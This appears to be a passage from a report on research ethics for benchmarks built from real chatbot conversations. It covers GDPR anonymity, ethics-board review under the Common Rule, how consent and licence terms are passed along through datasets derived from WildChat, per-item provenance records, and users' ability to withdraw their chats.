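Changing a few words of Marta's message wouldn't meet this guarantee, because the result would still depend heavily on what she wrote. Builders could train a text generator with differential privacy and publish the conversations it writes, but noise in the training can make those conversations less realistic. Pham and colleagues note that differentially private rewriting also requires carefully balancing privacy and usefulness. Tamkin and colleagues considered the guarantee difficult to apply to Clio's written descriptions and relied on layers of filtering instead.

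### When the law treats data as anonymous

The GDPR distinguishes pseudonymous data from anonymous data, to which it does not apply. Data are pseudonymous if someone can connect them to a person using additional information that the organisation keeps separately, such as a list matching code numbers to accounts. Pseudonymous data remain personal data for whoever holds that information, and the person keeps her rights. Data are anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, the time required and the available technology.

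Whether data count as anonymous can depend on who has them. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymous data need not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify the people they describe. A research team that receives redacted chats under a strict contract might benefit from this ruling. A public benchmark is harder to defend, because its recipients can include people who know the users and might recognize them.

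Removing a name is not enough. In *OC v Commission* (2024), the same court considered a press release that described a researcher without naming her. The release gave details including her nationality, her father's place of work and the approximate size of her grant. The court held that this was personal data because readers could work out who she was. Marta's chat contains similar identifying details.

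The test takes cost and technology into account, so data can also stop being anonymous. When Zhao and colleagues began collecting WildChat in 2023, identifying someone from scattered remarks might have taken an investigator hours. By 2026, Lermen and colleagues could have an agent attempt it for a few dollars. A builder who reuses an old dataset should check whether current models can identify people in it instead of relying on the original team's assessment.

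Anonymising a chat is itself a use of personal data, so a company needs a lawful basis for that step even if the GDPR doesn't apply to the result. It could often rely on legitimate interest rather than consent, but special rules apply to health information like Marta's and Tom's.

### Objections that anonymity does not answer

Suppose a company could make Marta's chat truly anonymous. Nobody could then use it to embarrass her or to tell her manager about Tom. The company would also have a practical reason not to ask for her consent later, because it would have to keep a record of which chat was hers. If exposure were the only possible harm, she would have little left to consent to.

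But Marta may care what the company does with her words even if no reader can trace them. She might not want her grief used to build a chatbot that keeps lonely people talking, or to benefit a company whose other products she thinks are harmful.

Medical research has faced the same objection. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood to university researchers, many believing it was for a diabetes study. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancient migrations, and some of that work contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. Members sued, and the university's governing board settled in 2010. Removing the donors' names would not have resolved their objection, which was to the research itself and its conclusions about them as a group.

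An objection like this shouldn't give every user a veto over every statistic. If the company only includes Marta's chat in a count of flattering replies, it publishes nothing distinctively hers, and clear notice with a chance to refuse may be enough. But a public benchmark item keeps her situation and perhaps her phrasing, and other companies may test their models on it for years. The builder should ask her before publishing such an item, even if it has removed every detail that could identify her. It should ask before anonymising the chat, because afterwards there may be no way to find it if she changes her mind.

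Some researchers already obtain consent and remove personal details. In Ammari and colleagues' study of students' ChatGPT histories, the review board required the team to get informed consent and to de-identify the chats before any researcher read them.

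## When does an ethics board review this work?

Ammari and colleagues got consent from their students and de-identified the chats because a committee had required both. Such committees review research on people before it starts. They are called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States and ethics review boards at many institutions elsewhere. Most American boards follow the Common Rule. According to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the policy became "common" in 1991, when 14 other federal departments and agencies adopted the department's basic protections.

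The revised Common Rule, reproduced in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), requires a board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest can't take part in a review, except to provide information. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. To approve one, it must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. It also checks consent, privacy and the fair selection of subjects.

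### Four questions under the Common Rule

HHS's version of the rule is Part 46 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* contains the current text. Four questions determine whether a federally funded benchmark project needs a board's review.

Section 46.102(l) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", and expressly includes testing and evaluation. A public benchmark that compares many companies' models almost certainly qualifies, but a test used only to decide whether one company's next model is ready may not. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation both informed release decisions and produced published findings about how to forecast misbehaviour.

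Under section 46.102(e), a living person is a human subject if researchers get information by interacting with that person, or if they obtain or use identifiable private information about that person. Private information includes anything people provide for a specific purpose and reasonably expect will not be made public, such as a medical record.

Tom can be a subject under the second route even though he has never dealt with the researchers, because the information only has to be about him. Around 2000, federal regulators criticised Virginia Commonwealth University over a twin study whose questionnaire asked a woman about her father's health. The university's board had not considered whether the relatives were subjects. Marta's sister can't be a subject because she has died, and the rule covers only living people.

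**Are the data identifiable?** They are if the investigator can "readily" find out who the person is. *FAQs from Applicants*, an older guide for people seeking federal research money, explains that this includes identifying someone indirectly, through a code. The test is narrower than the GDPR's, which also considers whether other people could identify the person. Marta's colleagues would recognise her chat, but a researcher in another city might have no idea who she is, and a board could then conclude that the chat is not identifiable.

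The word "readily" is harder to apply when an AI agent can name some people from redacted text for a few dollars. To keep up with such changes, the rule requires federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years and to publish a list of techniques that can make data identifiable.

**Does an exemption apply?** Section 46.104(d)(4) exempts some secondary research, which HHS, quoting the rule's preamble, describes as re-using information collected for another activity. Two of the exemption's four grounds are relevant here. The first covers identifiable information that is publicly available. The second covers information that researchers record in a form that doesn't readily identify anyone, as long as they don't contact the subjects or try to re-identify them. Both grounds also apply to children's data.

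Awkwardly, the ban on contact means that a team can use the second ground only if it never asks Marta whether it may publish her chat.

### A donated history, a share link and a public dataset

The answers differ for three common sources of chats, assuming in each case that the rule covers the project.

| | Donated chat history | Scraped share link | De-identified public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
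| Is it research? | Yes, if it aims at general findings | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Is there a human subject? | Yes, because researchers deal with the donor | Only if the chat is private and identifiable | Probably not, if researchers can't readily identify anyone |
| Does the secondary-research exemption apply? | Probably not | Probably, if the board considers the page public | Probably, if some people are still identifiable |
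| Likely result | A board reviews the study | Exempt, or outside the rule | Exempt, or outside the rule |

Donors are subjects even if the researchers remove every name, because the researchers interacted with them to get the chats. A separate exemption for surveys and interviews could cover a questionnaire that accompanies the donation, but not several hundred old conversations. If donors give broad consent to future research, later studies can go through a limited review, in which the board checks the privacy safeguards and whether the new study fits what the donors agreed to.

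The result for a share link depends on how a board reads "publicly available", which the rule doesn't define. A board that counts any page without a password as public will exempt the project, even if the chat names its author. Another board might consider that Marta sent the link only to her brother and treat the chat as private. The project could still be exempt on the second ground if the researchers removed identifying details as they recorded the chat.

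Someone who downloads a de-identified dataset rarely needs a board's approval. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County keeps a list of approved archives for its researchers, but in *Use of Publicly Available OR Identifiable Private Sources of Information* it asks them to contact the research office if merging public datasets may make people easier to identify. The same caution makes sense for a team that uses WildChat's hashed addresses to reassemble one person's chats.

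### Why companies' own tests fall outside the rule

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A private company can therefore come under it by taking a federal grant, but one that funds its own evaluations usually does not. The agencies that revised the rule in 2017 considered a modest extension to clinical trials without federal funding but did not adopt it, according to UNC's *Final (Revised) Common Rule*. States can go further, as Maryland does by applying the federal standards to research on people regardless of who funds it.

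The best-known example of this gap is Facebook's emotional contagion study. In a one-week experiment on 689,003 users in January 2012, Facebook showed some of them fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Their own posts then changed very slightly in the same direction. When Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic co-authors published the results in 2014, many people were angry that nobody had asked the users. The researchers had relied on Facebook's general data policy as consent. Cornell University's board had decided it did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment itself. The journal later published an expression of concern but acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule.

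Facebook then built its own review process. In *Evolving the IRB* (2016), Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, who both worked there, describe how managers screened proposals and sent sensitive ones to a group of employees that included experts in law and ethics. Microsoft Research runs its own IRB. Internal reviewers know how their company's data systems work, which an outside board might not, but they work for the organisation that wants the study done.

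AI companies' accounts of tests on users' chats mostly describe privacy controls, such as OpenAI's automatic removal of identifiers and Anthropic's restrictions on which chats its staff may read. These controls limit who sees a chat, but they don't require anyone outside the project to ask whether the study should use it.

A 2025 project on emotional reliance shows how the two systems work side by side. The MIT Media Lab ran an IRB-approved controlled trial with nearly 1,000 people. For the other half of the project, OpenAI analysed nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. In its announcement, OpenAI said it protected users by automating the analysis so that no human read the chats. Marta's chat could have been among the 40 million without any board considering it. Such an analysis, like a replay test, is still less intrusive than Facebook's experiment because it doesn't change what the user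 sees.

### What reviewers did in practice

Published datasets have had very different kinds of review, and the kind of review says little about how much permission people gave.

Yan and colleagues don't specify whether the board that approved ShareChat reviewed the project in full or found it exempt. A full review would mean that several people had considered users' privacy, while an exemption might mean only that an administrator had agreed that the pages were public.

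For *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) scraped the descriptions of 5,761,412 user-made characters from Character.AI, a site for role-play with chatbots, and studied 2,078 Reddit posts about the site. New York University's IRB judged the work exempt from full board review before the researchers collected any data.

Kieserman and colleagues nevertheless took several precautions. They reworded quotations from Reddit so that nobody could find the originals with a search engine, and they didn't name the forums. They collected both public characters and "unlisted" ones, which anyone with the address can open but the site's search doesn't show. They quoted only the public ones and removed the unlisted ones from the dataset they planned to share on request.

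An ethics review board at one of the researchers' institutions approved the chat donations used in *Bowling with ChatGPT*. Following the board's suggestions, the researchers promised to delete the chats within three years of the project's end. The deletion deadline is a good example of what review can add, because donors are unlikely to negotiate one and researchers have reasons to keep rare data.

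Zhao and colleagues describe a different arrangement for WildChat, in which Ai2's legal team reviews every release for compliance with data-protection law and ethical standards. Checking each release is an advantage, since a board might see a project only once. But the lawyers work for the dataset's publisher, so they are not independent of it, and a lawful release can still surprise the people whose conversations it contains.

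WildChat also had funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the Defense Department follows the Common Rule. The researchers ran the chatbot and asked its visitors for consent, so a board could reasonably have treated those visitors as human subjects. Zhao and colleagues don't mention an IRB decision. They may have received one without reporting it, or their institutions may have concluded that they didn't need one.

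Researchers outside universities may have no ethics board to review their work. Borges and Gill ran their study of an AI agent in group chats through a private company, and they say this meant they had no IRB requirement. They followed the third edition of the Association of Internet Researchers' ethical guidelines, published in 2020. The guidelines offer questions to consider for each project instead of fixed rules, and base the consent procedure on how vulnerable the participants are, how sensitive the data is and how public the setting was. The guidelines also suggest that researchers with too many subjects to contact can wait and seek consent only from the people they want to quote. A benchmark builder could likewise filter a million chats automatically and then seek consent from the thousand people whose chats it wants to publish.

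This unreviewed study did better than ShareChat in one respect, because Borges and Gill asked people for permission to use their messages and ShareChat did not. But nobody independent checked Borges and Gill's judgement, and Borges was selling a product based on the agent. They disclose this conflict of interest and tell readers to discount their claims accordingly.

### What conferences require

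Machine-learning conferences also check research ethics, but after researchers have collected the data. Under the code of ethics at NeurIPS, one of the largest, anyone who creates a dataset from real people's data should ask for explicit consent or explain why they could not. On its 2025 paper checklist, researchers who worked with human subjects also report whether they described the risks to participants and obtained IRB approval or an equivalent. Reviewers can refer a paper for a separate ethics review. The checklist for the main language-processing conferences includes similar questions about consent, identifying details and board approval.

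Conference rules mainly require disclosure. Authors can answer that the question about ethics board approval doesn't apply because they only downloaded public data, and under the Common Rule they will often be right. The rules also don't cover companies that never submit their internal benchmarks to a conference.

### What approval establishes

If a board has fully reviewed a study, readers know that people outside the research team found its risks reasonable and its privacy protections adequate. They can't conclude that everyone in the data consented, because a board can waive consent for some low-risk studies. An exemption establishes less. It means the project fits a category in the rule, and the board may not have weighed its risks.

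An ethics board can easily overlook third parties. The approval criteria concern risks to "subjects", so a board that considers Tom unidentifiable has no clear duty to weigh how publication could harm him. The rule does require boards to report unexpected problems that involve risks to subjects "or others", but the harm may have happened by then. HHS has given the problem some attention, and its *Revised Common Rule Resources* lists a 2021 workshop on risks to third parties and a 2024 workshop on human research with AI.

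Review is also weak on later uses. Under section 46.111(a)(2), boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, among the study's risks. A board can still ask whether strangers could identify Marta in a published file, because that is a direct risk of the study. But the rule probably excludes the worry that a company will use a benchmark of emotional dependence to build a chatbot that people find harder to leave. Once the file is public and de-identified, the next team may not need review, even if it selects only grieving people's chats.

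Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues described in 2021, tries to fill part of this gap. Applicants for certain grants must explain how their research could harm society and what they will do about it, and they receive the money only after a panel has considered their answer. A funder of safety benchmarks could use the same condition to ask about reuse and third parties.

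### Would review delay safety work?

A full board can approve a study only at a meeting with a majority of its members present, and many boards meet about once a month. If a company finds that a model encourages self-harm, it shouldn't have to wait weeks before testing a fix on real conversations. Full review of every evaluation could also push companies towards invented tests, which models more easily recognise as tests.

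The Common Rule has faster procedures that companies could copy. For listed kinds of research with no more than minimal risk, the board's chair or one experienced member can approve a study without a meeting. That reviewer can't reject it, so a doubtful case goes to the full board. A single reviewer can also approve minor changes to an existing study. Once a study has reached data analysis, it normally needs no further yearly review.

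A company could therefore have a method reviewed once and then use it for many models. The approval might cover automatic replay of recent chats from users who allow it, with no human readers and only aggregate results published. The team would have to go back to the reviewers if it wanted to have staff read the chats, keep some as a permanent test set, or publish them. Publication should get the slowest review, because a delay of a few weeks matters little when the test set will be used for years, and at least one reviewer should come from outside the company.

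## What should a benchmark record about where its items came from?

An ethics board reviews the project one team describes, but other teams may build on the published data for years. Many of them make derived benchmarks, which select or alter items from an earlier dataset. These teams never deal with the users, so they can respect the users' terms only if someone has written the terms down and passed them on. WildChat is a useful example because researchers have reused it often.

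### Where WildChat's conversations went

The WildChat team reserved 14,743 conversations for *WildBench*, a test of how well models handle difficult requests. To choose the tasks, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) dropped very short and very long queries, near-duplicates, and conversations that were toxic, not in English or longer than five turns. They kept only the last conversation from each device and discarded tasks that three models all rated easy. Human reviewers then cut a random sample of 1,500 tasks to 1,024. Each task includes the user's request, up to four earlier turns, and a checklist of five to ten questions for the judge model. The team published part of the benchmark and kept other reserved chats private so that developers couldn't train on them.

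*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used WildChat mainly to make training data. GPT-4 searched 148,715 multi-turn conversations for signs that the user was pleased or annoyed, and found them in about 12.8%. Marta's complaint that the draft sounded cold is the kind of remark it looked for. The team could have used her chat up to that point as a prompt, had GPT-4 summarise her wish for a warmer tone, and had a model write a new draft to match. The dataset has 20,281 pairs of better and worse replies. A separate test set of 540 examples comes from users whose chats the team kept out of the training set.

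*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), a tool that detects harmful requests and replies, keeps less of the conversation. Its training set of 86,759 items includes 1,888 real prompts, half of them harmful, from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Its test set contains only synthetic prompts, but users contributed to it indirectly, because GPT-4 extracted the tricks that people had tried on chatbots in the two datasets, and the team used them to disguise invented requests.

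*WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) needed even less from users' chats, only 7,919 named entities. The researchers asked 15 models to write about each entity and checked the answers against web sources. If the name of Marta's hospital had been on the list, it would have revealed nothing about her.

Of WildBench, WildGuard and WildHallucinations, only WildBench is a benchmark that curates a small set of difficult prompts from WildChat, but Sheahan and Carroll describe all three that way. The mistake doesn't harm their study, but someone who relied on their description to find out whether WildGuard's test contains real users' words would get the wrong answer.

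### How the account of consent changed

WildChat's user agreement allowed research, product development and publication. Lin and colleagues never mention this agreement, although they accept "all responsibility in case of rights violations". Rao and colleagues and Shi and colleagues name WildChat as a source but don't state in their main text what WildChat's users had agreed to. The abstract of *WildHallucinations* mentions only "user-chatbot conversations in the wild". Readers can still find the terms by following the citations back to the original WildChat paper, but they have to think to look.

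Some later papers do briefly describe the users' consent. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) explains that users consented twice to having their conversations collected and publicly released for research. It cites this consent as one justification for the study but accepts that users may still face some risk. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) extracted 275,635 requests for stories for *The Garden of Forking Prompts* and also report that users agreed to publication for research. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) calls the process "opt-in, anonymized chat sharing".

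These summaries would lead benchmark builders to different conclusions. Someone who read only "for research" might think a company couldn't use the chats to develop a product, though the original agreement allows this. Someone who read only "opt-in" wouldn't know which uses the person had opted into.

A single summary of consent works even less well for a mixed collection. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges, 177,692 from WildChat and the rest from ShareChat. WildChat's users had accepted a consent form, while ShareChat's had only created a link. The study needed only a sentence on each source. But a team drawing a benchmark from such a pool would need to record the source of each item, because no single statement about consent would be true of them all.

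### Three separate permissions

Suppose Marta had used WildChat. Her consent would have let the researchers use what she wrote about herself. A licence is the dataset publisher's permission to people who download it, and it can cover only the rights the publisher holds. The platform's terms are a contract between the chatbot's provider and whoever uses its service. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid customers from using its models' replies to develop competing models, and Marta can't lift that ban by agreeing to research. A benchmark builder may need all three permissions, and each can change independently.

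WildChat's licence has changed. Zhao and colleagues released the dataset under the ImpACT licences, which Ai2 wrote for its own data and models. These licences let people redistribute low-risk data, share only what they derive from medium-risk data, and share neither the data nor anything derived from it when the risk is high. The WildChat paper does not give the dataset's risk level, so a reader can't tell from it whether the licence allowed publishing a benchmark made of the chats.

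WildBench was released under Ai2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024), which requires anyone who shares a derived dataset to describe their changes, tell Ai2 what the new dataset is for, and pass on a list of banned uses. These include military surveillance and predicting from people's text whether they will commit a crime.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports that the larger WildChat release is now under the ODC-BY licence, which requires little more than attribution. Ai2 moved Dolma, a collection of text for training language models, to the same licence in April 2024 because researchers wanted more flexibility. In *Making a switch* (2024), Ai2 told people who already had Dolma that they could use their copies under the new terms and keep the old licence on any datasets they had derived from it.

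The change to a more permissive licence did not alter or extend what WildChat's users had agreed to. ODC-BY covers rights in the database as a whole and expressly excludes privacy and data-protection rights in its contents. If the earlier use restrictions no longer apply, users have lost a protection that most of them probably never knew about, and Ai2 did not need their permission to remove it.

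Licence information can also become unreliable as a benchmark spreads. Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry for *WildBench* lists the benchmark under CC-BY-4.0, which has no list of banned uses, while the WildBench paper names the ImpACT licence. The licence may have changed since 2024, or the entry may be mistaken. A builder who saw only the entry would not know about the discrepancy.

*sharetrawl* has a stricter, non-commercial licence. Its maintainers found most of the web addresses themselves, but they apply this licence to the whole dataset because it includes ShareChat, which carries the same one. If someone posted a Claude chat on a forum in 2026, her chat may therefore be covered by a restriction that another research team chose before she wrote it. She may be happy with that restriction, but it isn't evidence that she agreed to non-commercial research. The dataset card also states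 that the platforms' terms still apply to the conversations.

### What existing documentation leaves out

The best-known method for documenting a dataset is the datasheet, a standard list of questions that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. The questions cover why a team made the dataset, what it contains, how the team collected and cleaned it, and who maintains it. They also cover whether the people concerned consented, the exact words they agreed to, and whether they can later revoke their consent. Good answers to the consent questions would give a benchmark builder most of what they need to know about Marta. But a datasheet normally describes a whole dataset, and a single conversation can involve both people who agreed and people nobody asked. A team could truthfully answer "yes" because Marta consented, without disclosing that nobody asked Tom.

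A dataset card is the page that accompanies a dataset on a site such as Hugging Face. It usually begins with a short block of machine-readable entries, including language, size and licence, so people can search for datasets by licence. Consent has no standard entry there, but a team can describe it in the text below, where a search filter won't find it.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre, checks such claims independently. In 2023 it traced the sources and licences of more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. A later audit, *Consent in Crisis*, examined the robots.txt files and terms of about 14,000 web domains. "Consent" in that audit means the wishes of website owners. For a shared chat, the website owner is the chatbot company, and its instructions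 to crawlers aren't evidence of what Marta wanted.

Ai2's low-risk licence adds a form, the Derivative Impact Report, in which builders give details such as their name and the intended use. Ai2 designed it to take only a few minutes. People are more likely to complete a short form, but a builder could fill this one in without reading what users agreed to.

*sharetrawl* comes closer to what a benchmark needs because it keeps a record for each conversation. It has separate fields for the source of the link, when the chat took place and when the maintainers captured it, although 9,721 chats have neither date. The maintainers also publish a list of hashed web addresses. If Marta still had her link, she could hash it and check the list without downloading anyone's chats. The list goes back only to the last time the maintainers purged the dataset's history, so a missing hash wouldn't prove that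 her chat had never been in the dataset. No field records what the person who shared the chat had agreed to.

### A record for one item

In the invented record below, Marta used a free research chatbot like WildChat's, and a benchmark team then replaced Tom with a neighbour recovering from a heart operation.

| Field | Entry for Marta's item | Why a later builder needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Source and release | Research chatbot dataset, release 2 | Releases can differ in content and terms |
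| Consent wording and date | Saved copy of both screens, version of May 2023 | Summaries leave terms out, and screens change |
| Permitted uses | Research, product development, publication; training not mentioned | To compare a new use with the agreement |
| Edits | Software removed names; an editor changed a third party's circumstances; the team cut the last reply | To judge privacy and realism |
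| Third-party check | One living person described; two reviewers found him unrecognisable after editing | The user could not consent for him |
| Review decision | Full board approved publication of the edited text | An exemption would be weaker evidence |
| Licence and platform terms | ODC-BY; team checked the chatbot provider's terms in June 2026 | Consent doesn't settle either |
| Derived benchmarks | One, version 1.2 | To pass on corrections |
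| Withdrawal status | No request by 1 November 2026 | To avoid reusing an item its writer has withdrawn |

The release number matters because WildChat's later release runs more than a year longer than the first, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found huge spikes in daily conversations late in WildChat's collection period. If a builder wrote only "from WildChat", readers couldn't tell whether an item came from those months.

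The entry for permitted uses should be based on the consent screen, never on the licence. If the screen did not mention a use, the entry should mark it as unmentioned, so that the next team has to make its own decision instead of relying on someone else's guess.

Keeping these records would not take long for a small benchmark. Items from the same service usually share a consent screen, a licence and a review decision, so the team can enter those once. It has to record the edits, the third-party check and the withdrawal status for each item, but someone should be reading each chat before publication anyway.

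Several fields could identify Marta or Tom if the team published them in full. An identification number from the source dataset would lead readers to the unedited chat and, in WildChat's case, to a hashed IP address that links the chat to Marta's other conversations. Someone could match the exact minute she clicked "OK" to a log held elsewhere. An edit history that read "changed chemotherapy to heart surgery" would reveal Tom's real illness. The team should publish only the month and the type of edit, and keep the rest in a private record.

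A random number can connect the public and private records. A hash of the original text would be a poor substitute, because anyone with a copy of the source dataset could hash every chat in it and find the match. Even a random number gives limited protection if the source is public, since a reader can search for the chat that most resembles the edited one.

If a benchmark uses public prompts unaltered, its builders could release only identification numbers and labels, and other researchers would fetch the text from the source dataset. This would identify the source of every item exactly and avoid creating another copy of the text. It would defeat the purpose of rewriting Marta's chat, though, because readers could use the number to find the original.

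### Finding test items in training data

A model that has trained on a test can score well without behaving better in general. Some builders mark their files to help prevent this. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, includes a special string of characters so that developers can find the file and leave it out of training. Lin and colleagues point out that individual examples can still leak when other documents quote them. The string also helps only if people keep it when they copy the file.

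An item's record gives developers more to search for when they check their training data for benchmark items. If a team has rewritten Marta's chat, searching for the benchmark's wording will miss the original. A developer who can ask the team for the source number can search for both versions. The list of derived datasets also helps, because a developer who never downloaded WildChat may still have trained a model on its prompts through WildFeedback.

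Testers who can't see a model's training data can use release dates to check for leakage. Suppose a new model flatters the user in 8% of its replies to items that were public before its training, and in 14% of its replies to items the builder had withheld. The model may have learned the public items, or those items may provoke less flattery. To find out which, testers can run an older model that finished training before either group was published. If it flatters users about 15% of the time in both groups, the items are probably similar and leakage is the likelier explanation. If it shows the same gap as the new model, the difference probably lies in the items. This comparison requires withheld items, so builders should keep some chats in reserve, as the WildChat team did, and record which ones.

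## Can a person withdraw a conversation after release?

A benchmark builder who has kept a private record of where each item came from can remove Marta's chat from their own file in a few minutes. But by the time she asks, the chat could also be in five kinds of places that other people control, and those people may never receive her request.

| Where the chat is | Possible remedy | What may remain |
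|---|---|---|
| The company's log | Marta deletes the chat and the company erases it | Copies a court has ordered the company to keep, or de-identified research copies |
| The master dataset | The maintainers publish a version without it | Older versions that stay online |
| Downloaded copies | The maintainers ask downloaders to delete it | Copies whose holders never hear of the request or ignore it |
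| Derived benchmarks | Each builder removes the item and issues a new version | Saved model replies that quote the chat |
| Models trained on the text | The developer leaves it out of the next model, or tries to remove its influence | Whatever existing models learned from it |

Deleting a chat from a company's log has no effect on the other four and only a limited effect within the company. Anthropic promises that it will not use a deleted conversation for "future model training", but this doesn't change any model it has already trained on the chat. The promise also doesn't mention tests, and the company may be unable to find Marta's chat in a test set once it has de-identified it.

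### How people ask for removal

WildChat's maintainers ask anyone requesting removal for a reason and the hash of each conversation, a code that identifies it in the dataset. Without an account, Marta would have to find the code by searching for her own words among 4.7 million conversations, and she might then struggle to prove she wrote them. Deshmukh and colleagues report that the latest version of WildChat leaves out users who asked to be removed, so the procedure has worked for some people.

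Maintainers have reason to want proof that a conversation is the requester's, because if anyone could remove any item, a company could ask them to delete the ones its model fails. But wrongly refusing a request could leave details of someone's illness on the internet, which is worse than losing one conversation from the dataset. Weak evidence should therefore be enough for a single chat, and maintainers can save closer checks for requests that cover hundreds.

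To remove a chat, the maintainers of *sharetrawl* need only its share link. They accept requests from anyone who appears in the conversation, so Tom could make one too if he knew the link. They drop the chat from the next weekly release and erase the repository's earlier versions, so nobody can download the chat from them. They keep only a hash of the link as a record of the removal. They also know which approved applicants to notify, and those applicants must then delete the chat.

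To have a conversation removed, people must post its link in a discussion on the dataset's community page, which draws attention to the chat they want to hide. A private form would avoid this.

*MONET* (2026) describes a large image dataset whose maintainers keep old versions online so that other researchers can reproduce results, and apply removals only to the latest version. Anyone can then compare two versions to find the pictures that have disappeared, including those that people wanted removed. Erasing old versions would prevent this comparison for everyone except people who already have copies.

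The Stack, a large collection of computer code for training language models, shows how hard it is to remove data from copies people have already downloaded. Its publisher, the research project BigCode, planned to remove flagged code every three months and required downloaders to update to the newest permitted version. But people had downloaded the dataset 50,200 times by 3 May 2023, according to The Turing Way, a guide to research practice, and nobody can check that many copies.

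In *Legal issue(s)*, a programmer named arborelia complained that version 2.0.1 was still available with code that BigCode had removed from version 2.1, and that BigCode had trained its own StarCoder2 model on the older version. In *Queries for the latest usable version*, another user, kiyono, asked whether the update rule, which mentions only copies of the dataset, meant that developers had to retrain their models after each release.

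Builders of derived benchmarks can avoid making new copies if they release only identification numbers and labels, as Deshmukh and colleagues plan to do. If WildChat's maintainers remove a chat, its number no longer leads to any text. *Presentation, Not Mechanism* (2026), which introduces a benchmark built from public GitHub discussions and Wikipedia revisions, similarly uses source links. Its builders also remove an item from their index when someone deletes the original page or asks them to. Removal keeps later users from fetching the text but doesn't delete copies that others have already downloaded.

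### What happened to datasets that their creators withdrew

The best evidence on how long copies of withdrawn data survive comes from photo and video datasets. In April 2019, Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a face-recognition dataset whose "celebrities" included private individuals, and the creators of DukeMTMC took down their footage of people on Duke University's campus. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan later checked a 20% sample of the papers that cited each dataset or its derivatives. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021) reports that they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC among sampled papers published in 2020. If the sample was representative, the totals were about 270 and 365. The researchers regard their counts as lower bounds.

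Most of this use came through derivatives. Peng and colleagues could not find the original DukeMTMC files, so in that sense the withdrawal had worked, but researchers used two derived datasets that still contained its images. For MS-Celeb-1M, the team found five such datasets and 20 online repositories that still offered models trained on the images. Microsoft's licence had allowed only non-commercial research, but the models in 18 of the repositories the team found were under licences that permitted commercial use.

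Unclear notices may be one reason withdrawn datasets keep circulating. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) examined six datasets that their creators had withdrawn or partly withdrawn. Three had disappeared from their websites without explanation. Only the creators of Tiny Images, a collection with offensive labels, had publicly asked people to stop using it and delete their copies. Tiny Images still circulated widely, so a clear request isn't enough. Someone had put MS-Celeb-1M on a file-sharing site less than two months after Microsoft removed it.

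Scientific papers have a much better system of retraction notices, and even that often fails. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that about a third of 38,422 retracted papers are in peS2o, a collection of academic text for training language models. In a separate random sample of 400 retracted papers, 53% had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. The scholarly index OpenAlex correctly marked nearly all of that sample as retracted, so the information was available to anyone who checked.

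People have less reason to seek out and repost one withdrawn chat among a million than the famous datasets in these cases. They are also less likely to hear about the withdrawal, because newspapers won't report Marta's request. Her chat may survive mainly because people don't know they should delete it.

### Erasure rights in Europe

The GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. WildChat's users consented with a couple of clicks and didn't have to give a reason. Where the GDPR applies, a withdrawal request that requires a hash and a reason seems unlikely to meet that standard. Withdrawal isn't retroactive, so a benchmark score calculated beforehand remains lawful.

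Withdrawing consent also gives a person a right to erasure, unless the organisation has another lawful basis for keeping the data. If a company relied on legitimate interest from the start, Marta has no consent to withdraw. She can object instead, and the company must then stop processing the data and erase them unless it can show compelling reasons that override her interests. Tom can also object, since the data about his illness are his as well as hers. OpenAI says it may refuse people's requests to remove information about themselves from ChatGPT after weighing several factors, including continuing public interest in the information.

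An organisation normally has a month to respond to an erasure request. If it has made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps, given the cost and the available technology, to tell others who are using the data that the person wants copies erased. Maintainers with a list of approved users can email them, but those who offered an open download may be able to do little more than post a notice. An organisation doesn't have to act on a request if it can't tell which data belong to the person, unless she gives it enough information to find out.

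A separate exception for research lets an organisation with suitable safeguards refuse erasure if it would probably make the research impossible or "seriously impair" it. A benchmark builder would struggle to show that removing one item in a thousand would do this. The argument is stronger if hundreds of people withdraw at once, or if another team is checking a published result that depends on the exact text. Even then, the exception could more easily justify keeping a restricted copy for that check than leaving the chat on a public website.

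Under American research rules, participants can leave a study at any time without penalty, but federal guidance generally lets researchers keep and analyse the data they have already collected.

### When a court forbids deletion

A litigation hold is a duty to preserve possible evidence for a lawsuit, and it can override a company's normal deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. In May 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, because the newspaper and other plaintiffs wanted evidence of what the model had produced. EFF, an American digital-rights group, objected that the order made OpenAI store consumer conversations indefinitely even if users tried to delete them.

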